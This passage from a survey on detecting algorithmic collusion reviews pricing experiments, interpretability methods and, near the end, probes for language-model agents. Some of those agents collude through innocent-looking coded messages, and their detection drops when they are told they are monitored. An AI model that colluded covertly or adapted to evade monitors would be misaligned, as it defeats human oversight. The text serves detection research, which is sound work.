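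In the earlier two-price market, payoffs range from 11.8 to 36.8, a gap of 25. A permanent return to low prices lowers a seller's payoff from 33.7 to 22.3 per round, a drop of 11.4, so the distance must be at least 11.4/25, or about 0.46.

A positive distance does not prove that a seller is punishing its rival, because a seller that simply maximises its current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. A large distance is still a reason to run a forced deviation.

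The resulting intervention, CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), changes how the sellers learn in two ways. First, it reduces each seller's reward by a penalty of λ times the distance, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The program estimates the distance from the last 500 rounds and counts a price below the recent median as a defection. Second, every 100 rounds the program gives each seller five synthetic experiences in which it undercuts and nobody retaliates. The synthetic experiences are necessary because two sellers that always charge the high price have a distance of 0 and so receive no penalty.

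In the logit market with two sellers and 15 prices, CURB lowered the collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003 with a penalty of λ = 0.2 and to 0.002 with λ = 0.5, while λ = 0.05 had almost no effect. With three sellers, λ = 0.2 reduced collusion only partly, and λ = 0.5 brought the index close to zero. CURB with λ = 0.5 also removed collusion in a quantity-setting game, where hiding rivals' exact quantities reduced it only partly. It substantially reduced collusion between deep Q-networks in the pricing game. Each condition had 20 runs.

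Sivachandran and Paleja also proved that when the penalty is strong enough, no penal code with real punishments is a resting point of learning. The proof covers two players and requires λ to be at least as large as the range of possible payoffs. This range works out to about 1 in their units, where the full-cartel profit is 1. All their experiments used a λ of 0.5 or less, so the proof does not explain the results.

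The separate tests of the penalty and the synthetic experiences provide evidence on the dispute over deterrence. With λ = 0.2, the penalty alone only partly lowered the index, and the synthetic experiences alone hardly changed it. The synthetic experiences worked once the penalty discouraged retaliation, which suggests that real retaliation had been teaching sellers not to undercut. After training with only the penalty, at λ = 0.5, the rival no longer responded to a forced price cut. However, the full method also gives sellers experience of profitable undercutting, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe they lack, so CURB's success fits both accounts of why prices were high.

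### Enforcement by language-model agents

Some agents choose at random, so two runs of the same market can differ even without an intervention. To control for this, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and gave both copies the same random draws. They then forced a deviation in one copy and compared the rival's behaviour across the two. If a seller cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63 and the rival follows to 1.63, the response is 1 per unit of the cut. A seller that only maximises current profit responds by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit, so they count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and the deviation is unprofitable.

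By this standard, Q-learners in the pricing game enforce collusion. They responded by 1.3 per unit, and the deviation lost money. This agrees with the forced cuts in the audit, but Tran and Yu did not compute the best plan against these sellers. In a trading game, Q-learners traded less aggressively than expected under competition and earned about 46% of the extra profit a cartel could make. Yet when one Q-learner traded more, its rivals never reacted and the deviation was profitable. The Q-learners had abandoned aggressive orders during learning because random trading by others made those orders look unprofitable.

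Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to set prices against different rivals. One rival was a copy of the model and another played tit-for-tat. A third, the cheater, undercut the full-cartel price in about half of the rounds unless a costly price war deterred it. After training, each model played a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind. A price index of 1 means the full-cartel price.

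| Training rival | Price index | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Effect on the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Gains |
| The cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | Loses |

The last two models charged almost the same prices and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the model trained against the cheater punished rivals that undercut it. The model trained against tit-for-tat had only learned not to undercut, so two copies of it kept prices high even though either could have earned more by cutting its price.

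Enforcement by the other model was weak. It appeared in four of nine runs, and even when copies matched each other's price cuts, a cut of up to 5% was still profitable. The model never learned the price war that would have deterred the cheater. In each run, it tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, the model learned it in all four runs, though mostly in situations like those where they had forced it. This result, like the audit, suggests that agents may fail to learn a profitable strategy because they rarely try it.

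Of nine language models that set prices without training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Its written notes mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of responses. Such mentions were poor evidence that a model would retaliate, because some of the other models also made them, in up to 16% of responses, but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

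### Using the tests in three-player zero-sum games

None of these studies tested a three-player zero-sum game, so the following is an inference from how the tests work and from the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, the forced deviation is the earlier replay test applied to one member of a suspected pair. A later loss larger than the gain from deviating shows that betrayal is punished, but the outsider may have caused the loss by exploiting the changed play. Replaying the outsider's original moves would isolate the partner's response. The researcher should also override the outsider's move once, because any policy that depends on history may react to a change. A partner that reacts the same way to this override as to the forced deviation is not specifically punishing betrayal. The test cannot be used on the colluding pair in the heads-or-tails game, because neither member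 can profit from betrayal.

Rematching would need two separate swaps, one replacing a member of the pair with an agent from another run and the other replacing the outsider. If the pair's gain disappears with the new partner but survives with the new outsider, it depends on a convention between the two original members. If it disappears with the new outsider, it probably came from the old outsider's mistakes. Goodman's tournament agents could often recognise partners from other runs, so collusion doesn't always end when partners change.

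The best-response calculation would be misleading for frozen Q-learners in rock-paper-scissors. The history fully determines their moves, so an outsider that knows both policies can win every round, whether or not the pair colludes. A new outsider that has to learn from experience would be a more useful opponent.

To use total variation distance, the researcher would have to define a cooperative round, for example as one in which the pair make different moves. The measure could still miss collusion, because a pair that secures 1/9 per round with fixed, independent mixes never responds to history and so has a distance of 0. It could also flag an agent that is only exploiting a pattern in its rivals' play. CURB's penalty would have both problems. It could also make Q-learners easier to beat, because they can vary their moves only by responding to history.

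## Reading learned policies

Courts usually require evidence of communication because, as Harrington explains, outsiders struggle to identify the strategies of human managers. A pricing program's strategy, by contrast, is stored in a file that a researcher can read without changing anything in the game. How much the researcher can learn from it depends on how many actions and past rounds the policy covers, and on whether it is a table or a neural network.

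### Drawing a Q-table as a graph

If two Q-learners remember one round and have stopped exploring, their Q-tables determine exactly one next state for every state. A researcher can draw each state as a point with an arrow to the next state. This policy graph shows everything the sellers could do from any starting state while their tables stay fixed.

In the earlier two-price market, H is the price of 1.93 and L is the price of 1.47. In this example, both sellers have learned the table below, which uses that market's profits and a discount factor of 0.95. Each state lists the seller's own last price first.

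| State | Estimate for H | Estimate for L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 674.0 | 666.3 | H |
| HL | 641.3 | 662.6 | L |
| LH | 641.3 | 662.6 | L |
| LL | 674.0 | 666.3 | H |

Each seller charges H if both charged the same price in the last round, and L otherwise. The graph has four arrows:

- HH → HH
- HL → LL
- LH → LL
- LL → HH

After HH, both sellers charge H again, so the high price persists. If one of them undercuts, both charge L in the next round and then return to H. The undercutter gains 3.1 at first and loses 11.4 during the punishment, or 10.8 after discounting. Its net loss of 7.7 equals the difference between the two estimates for HH.

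Now suppose each seller charges H only if both charged L in the last round. HH then leads to LL, and LL leads back to HH, so prices alternate. HL and LH also lead to LL, so a low round follows every high round whether or not anybody undercut. The low rounds are therefore not punishments, although they look like them. A seller that undercuts in a high round earns 36.8 instead of 33.7 and loses nothing later.

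Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found both rules among Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first is known as win-stay, lose-shift, and they call the second win-shift-lose-shift. They tested three payoffs for mutual cooperation and four discount factors, and compared the agents with people playing the same games. People cooperated more than Q-learners with the standard learning settings in all 12 combinations. Where both groups cooperated often, people mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which answers a defection by defecting from then on. The Q-learners also used tit-for-tat but hardly ever grim trigger. When the agents switched partners within larger groups during training, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became common.

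The arrows show that defection is punished, but not whether the punishment is severe enough to deter it. In Kasberger and colleagues' game, a lone defector gets 50, and each player gets 25 if both defect. If each player gets 48 from mutual cooperation, a defector gains 2 and then loses 23 in one round of punishment, so win-stay, lose-shift deters defection at any discount factor above about 0.09. If each player gets 32 from mutual cooperation, a defector gains 18 and then loses only 7, so the same strategy, with the same arrows, does not deter defection at any discount factor.

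The estimates in a trained table are less reliable than the arrows, which depend only on which entry is highest. Both entries must be accurate for the gap between them to equal the loss from undercutting, and estimates for rarely tried actions may be inaccurate.

The 27 states of three-player rock-paper-scissors still fit on a page. A market with 15 prices has 225 states, which are too many to read by eye, but a program can follow every transition and list the cycles.

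### What averages hide

Researchers often train hundreds of pairs of agents and report one average. Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* examined what such an average can hide. Two Q-learners took turns setting one of seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Buyers chose the cheaper seller, production cost nothing, and each seller saw only its rival's last price. A full cartel would charge 1/2 and earn 0.125 per seller in each period, compared with a competitive benchmark of 0.061.

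Siegieda ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 periods, analysed the last 50,000 periods of each, and used k-means clustering to group sessions with similar average lower and higher prices.

| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | 0.094 |
| Both charge 1/2 | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |

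The overall average profit was 0.109, a collusion index of 0.75. Only a quarter of the sessions reached the cartel price and nearly a third never settled on any price, so this average does not describe a cartel that consistently falls a little short. The average price works out to about 0.42, which was not among the seven prices the sellers could charge.

In the cycling sessions, the sellers undercut each other for a while, and then one jumped back to a high price before prices fell to the competitive level. Prices in these sessions averaged about 0.46, close to the cartel price, even though frequent price cuts can look like competition.

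Siegieda also gave the sellers unequal memories and concluded that this stabilises collusion. The cycles disappeared when one seller had no memory, but 74.2% of sessions then settled at a price of 1/6, where profit is only 0.069. The average index implied by the figures falls from 0.75 to about 0.3. The paper nevertheless ranks prices in this condition above those with equal memories, which contradicts its results. When one seller remembered two periods and the other remembered one, 51.2% of sessions reached the cartel price. Prices cycled in only 5.0% of sessions in this condition, and in those the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 while its rival earned 0.059.

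Clustering by price cannot distinguish sellers that would punish undercutting from sellers that never learned to undercut, because both may charge 1/2. Siegieda adds a best-response test, but as printed, the test compares the estimate for the chosen price with the highest estimate in the seller's own table. A seller that has stopped exploring always chooses the price with the highest estimate, so it passes even if its estimates are wrong. Each table has only 49 entries, so a researcher could instead compute the true best response to the rival's table.

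### Mutual information between moves

An observer who has no access to the policies can still look for coordination in the moves. Mutual information measures how much knowing one player's move reduces uncertainty about another's. For players A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of moves. The unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss.

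In the rock-paper-scissors pair that uses a shared signal to avoid matching, each of the six combinations of different moves has probability 1/6, and each player makes each move a third of the time. If the players were independent, each combination would have probability 1/9. The ratio of the actual probability to the independent one is 3/2 for all six combinations, so the mutual information is log₂(3/2) = log₂ 3 − 1, or about 0.58 bits. For an independent pair, every ratio is 1 and the mutual information is 0.

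Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) proposed this measure in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* as a sign of collusion that does not depend on a particular game's rules. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it to poker, where players act in turn and hold private cards. Honest poker players also respond to each other's bets, so a positive value in poker needs to be compared with values from games without collusion.

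High mutual information does not mean that the pair gains. The table compares mutual information with the pair's joint payoff per round against a random outsider. Both are calculated from the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors.

| How the pair plays | Mutual information (bits) | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same random move every time | 1.58 | −1/3 |
| A plays at random, B always beats A | 1.58 | +1/6 |
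| Never match, all six combinations equally likely | 0.58 | +1/6 |
| Independent, each move with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, mixes (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 0 | +1/9 |
| A always rock, B always paper | 0 | +1/6 |

The pair that always matches has the highest possible mutual information and loses the most. When B always beats A, the mutual information is equally high, but A is the main victim. In the last two pairs, each member's moves are independent of the other's, so the mutual information is zero, yet both pairs gain. The pair with the fixed mixes keeps its 1/9 even against a capable outsider. An observer could notice that A never plays paper and B never plays rock, but badly trained agents also neglect moves.

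Partial coordination is also hard to detect. If the pair follows its signal in half of the rounds and plays independently in the rest, its gain falls by half, to 1/12 per round, but the mutual information falls from 0.58 to about 0.10 bits. If the pair follows the signal in a tenth of the rounds, it still takes 5 points per 300 rounds from a random outsider, with a mutual information of about 0.004 bits. Independent random players show more than that by chance, about 0.01 bits on average in 300 rounds and roughly 0.2 bits in a sample of 13 rounds.

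Players can also appear to coordinate because they react to the same events. If A and B each copy the outsider's last move and the outsider plays at random, they always match and score 1.58 bits, even if neither takes the other into account. The usual remedy is to compare only rounds that follow the same public history. However, frozen Q-learners always make the same move after a given history, so their moves don't vary within such a comparison and the result is 0 even for a colluding pair.

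The measure suits pricing games even less. Two sellers that charge the cartel price in every round have a mutual information of 0. The win-shift-lose-shift pair has a mutual information of 1 bit, even though it alternates between high and low prices and does not deter undercutting.

### Predicting prices with decision trees

Schlechtinger's dissertation examines how well an outsider can predict sellers' prices in the Mannheim market simulation. The data come from three PPO sellers in the version where buyers spread out across sellers. Schlechtinger trained a decision tree, a model that classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether a seller's next price would be lower, equal or higher. The tree used only the episode number, the round number and the current price.

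The first tree was right 98.6% of the time, but prices rose so often that always predicting a rise would have been right 92.3% of the time. The tree's accuracy increased from 82.5% early in training to about 100% at the end. A second tree predicted the price itself with an average error of 0.048, compared with 0.244 for assuming the price would not change.

A Fourier transform, which breaks a series into repeating waves, also showed a regular cycle of about 12.5 rounds in the second half of training. The Hurst exponent fell from about 0.6 to −0.1. This exponent is above 0.5 when a series tends to continue in the same direction and below 0.5 when it tends to reverse. The negative value is outside the measure's usual range, so it is better read as a sign of regular reversals than as an exact estimate.

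Schlechtinger suggests that the agents could probably also predict each other, and that they may have made themselves predictable on purpose, as a kind of implicit protocol. The tree does not support this, because its inputs do not include any rival's price, so its accuracy cannot show that any seller responds to another.

One seller on its own could produce the same pattern. Under the printed price formula, a step of 0 raises the price. Suppose a seller chooses −2 whenever its price is above 2.7 and 0 otherwise. Its price climbs from about 1.11 to 2.71 over 12 rounds and falls in the thirteenth, so it rises in 92.3% of rounds, the same share as in Schlechtinger's data. A decision tree that split only on whether the price was above 2.7 would predict every change of direction, even though this seller ignores its rivals.

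A seller that always charges the competitive price is just as predictable as one that colludes. In rock-paper-scissors, regular patterns of play, including the learning stages that Schlechtinger and colleagues saw, may show only that the agents have learned badly. Schlechtinger accepts that prices can suggest collusion but not prove it.

A more informative test would compare two predictors of a seller's price, one that uses only the seller's own past prices and one that also uses its rivals' past prices. If the second is more accurate, the rivals' prices help explain what the seller does, although the seller may be reacting to them as part of ordinary competition.

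Schlechtinger then used predictability to decide when to intervene. When a tree could predict a seller too well, a supervising program reversed the seller's price change, replaced it with a random one or repeated the previous one. None of these interventions stopped the high prices or the oscillations. Schlechtinger reports more success with changes to the sellers' rewards. But rewarding unpredictability alone would be a poor rule, because it would penalise a seller that always charged the competitive price.

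In *Detecting a Colluding Subset in a Simple Two-Dimensional Game*, Laasonen and Smed used decision trees to detect collusion itself. They generated data with synthetic players, calculated how well each feature of play indicated collusion, and then examined trees learned from the data. The same approach would work in rock-paper-scissors if the researcher trained a tree on games with and without a built-in colluding pair. The tree could still miss a pair that colluded differently from those in the examples.

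### Making a pricing network readable

A researcher can treat a deep Q-network as a table if it has few possible inputs. For a network that sees one past round of three-player rock-paper-scissors, the researcher can feed in all 27 inputs, record the chosen moves and draw the policy graph. With three past rounds there are 19,683 inputs, which a computer can still list, but with ten there are about 200 trillion, which is too many to list.

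Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, kept the number of inputs small by design. The sellers competed in Calvano and colleagues' market with 15 prices. The program stored the last eight rounds but gave each network only four facts about them:

1. the seller's own price level
2. the rival's price level
3. whether the rival's price had recently dropped sharply, dropped mildly, held, risen mildly or risen sharply
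4. whether that movement was short, medium or persistent

These facts combined into 375 states. In each state, the network chose one of six moves relative to the rival's price: a large cut of either of two sizes, a slight undercut, a match, or an increase of one or three steps on the price list. A researcher can therefore read the policy as rules such as "match a rival whose price has dropped sharply".

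Banerjee trained 100 pairs. With exploration off, the average price was 1.646, which is 38% of the way from the one-round equilibrium price of 1.473 to the cartel price. To check what the networks had learned, Banerjee held the rival's price two or three steps above or below its usual path for five rounds and recorded the seller's response. The last column gives the change in the most profitable one-round reply, calculated from the demand formula for a rival that starts at 1.646, with prices not restricted to the list.

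| Change in rival's price | Trained seller's response | Change in one-round best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Up 0.157 (two steps) | +0.099 | +0.067 |
| Down 0.157 (two steps) | −0.057 | −0.068 |
| Down 0.236 (three steps) | −0.074 | −0.101 |

Banerjee concludes that the sellers punish price cuts and, unlike some earlier Q-learners, accommodate price rises, as the theory of collusion predicts. But a seller with no interest in collusion would change its price in the same directions, and it would respond to a cut by lowering its price more than the trained sellers did. The responses alone are therefore weak evidence of punishment.

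Banerjee's forced deviations are stronger evidence. A large cut from a high starting price lost money overall because of what happened in later rounds. Banerjee then trained new sellers in a market where buyers had committed in advance to a seller that cut its price far enough. The same cut was profitable there, and the average price was about 6% above the one-round equilibrium, compared with about 12% without the commitments.

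Banerjee's method makes a network readable by restricting what it can learn. A seller cannot develop a strategy based on anything outside the four facts, such as an exact sequence of prices used as a code. The method also does not help with an existing network that takes a long history as input, like the one Schlechtinger and colleagues trained on rock-paper-scissors. The 375 states give a complete list of choices but not a complete policy graph, because the program discards details that affect which state comes next. Two price histories can therefore produce the same state and then lead to different ones.

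### Activations of language models

A language model has too many possible inputs to list, but researchers can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether some condition holds.

Rose and colleagues trained probes to detect collusion in groups of language-model agents. Their benchmark, NARCBench, runs each scenario with and without private instructions telling some of the agents to collude. They trained the probes on committee discussions in 50 scenarios. Each probe scores one agent, and the detection framework, HELIOS, combines the scores into a verdict on the group.

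The best way to combine the scores depends on which agents are colluding, and this is unknown. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. The highest score in the group is a good indicator when a few agents show strong signs of collusion, but the average is better when many show weak signs. In the experiments, no single method was best on every task, as the theory had suggested.

Collusion was hardest to detect from the agents' messages in a blackjack game where colluders counted cards and passed information through innocent-looking public messages. Claude models that read the transcripts could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples of the signalling method. When Claude Sonnet saw examples from the probes' training data instead, it detected 11 of 20 collusive games.

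On this task, the best probe method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen collusive run higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and 0.5 is chance. Anyone using probes as a monitor would have to choose a method in advance, and it might do worse than the best one. They would also need to set a threshold for raising an alarm. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which colluding agents were told that they were being monitored. The probes still ranked the runs well, but the share of collusive runs they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

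The probes transferred only partly to environments where collusion emerged during play without instruction, so they may have learned to detect the instruction as well as the coordination. This seriously limits their use for studying agents that learn to collude from rewards. Reading the messages is not always an alternative, since in one of these environments the agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

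*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) presents J-PACT, a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It applies to agents that share a model and a role. It searches their internal states, in what the paper calls the J-space, for information that a colluding pair shares with no other agent. On the committee scenarios, J-PACT kept 85% of the trained probes' advantage over chance, so if a probe scored 0.90, J-PACT would score about 0.84. On the blackjack task, it matched the probes when both had the same number of observations.

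J-PACT can separate a colluding pair from the other agents, but it cannot determine which group is colluding. With four agents, either pair could be the colluding one. With three, the ambiguity should disappear because the agent on its own has nobody to collude with. The tests used agents instructed to collude, so they do not show whether J-PACT would detect an alliance that agents had learned from rewards.

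The small language models that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater would be a useful test of both methods, because they charged almost the same high prices but differed in whether they punished undercutting. A detector that flagged both sets of models equally would be responding to high prices or something else they shared, while one that separated them might be detecting the punishment itself.
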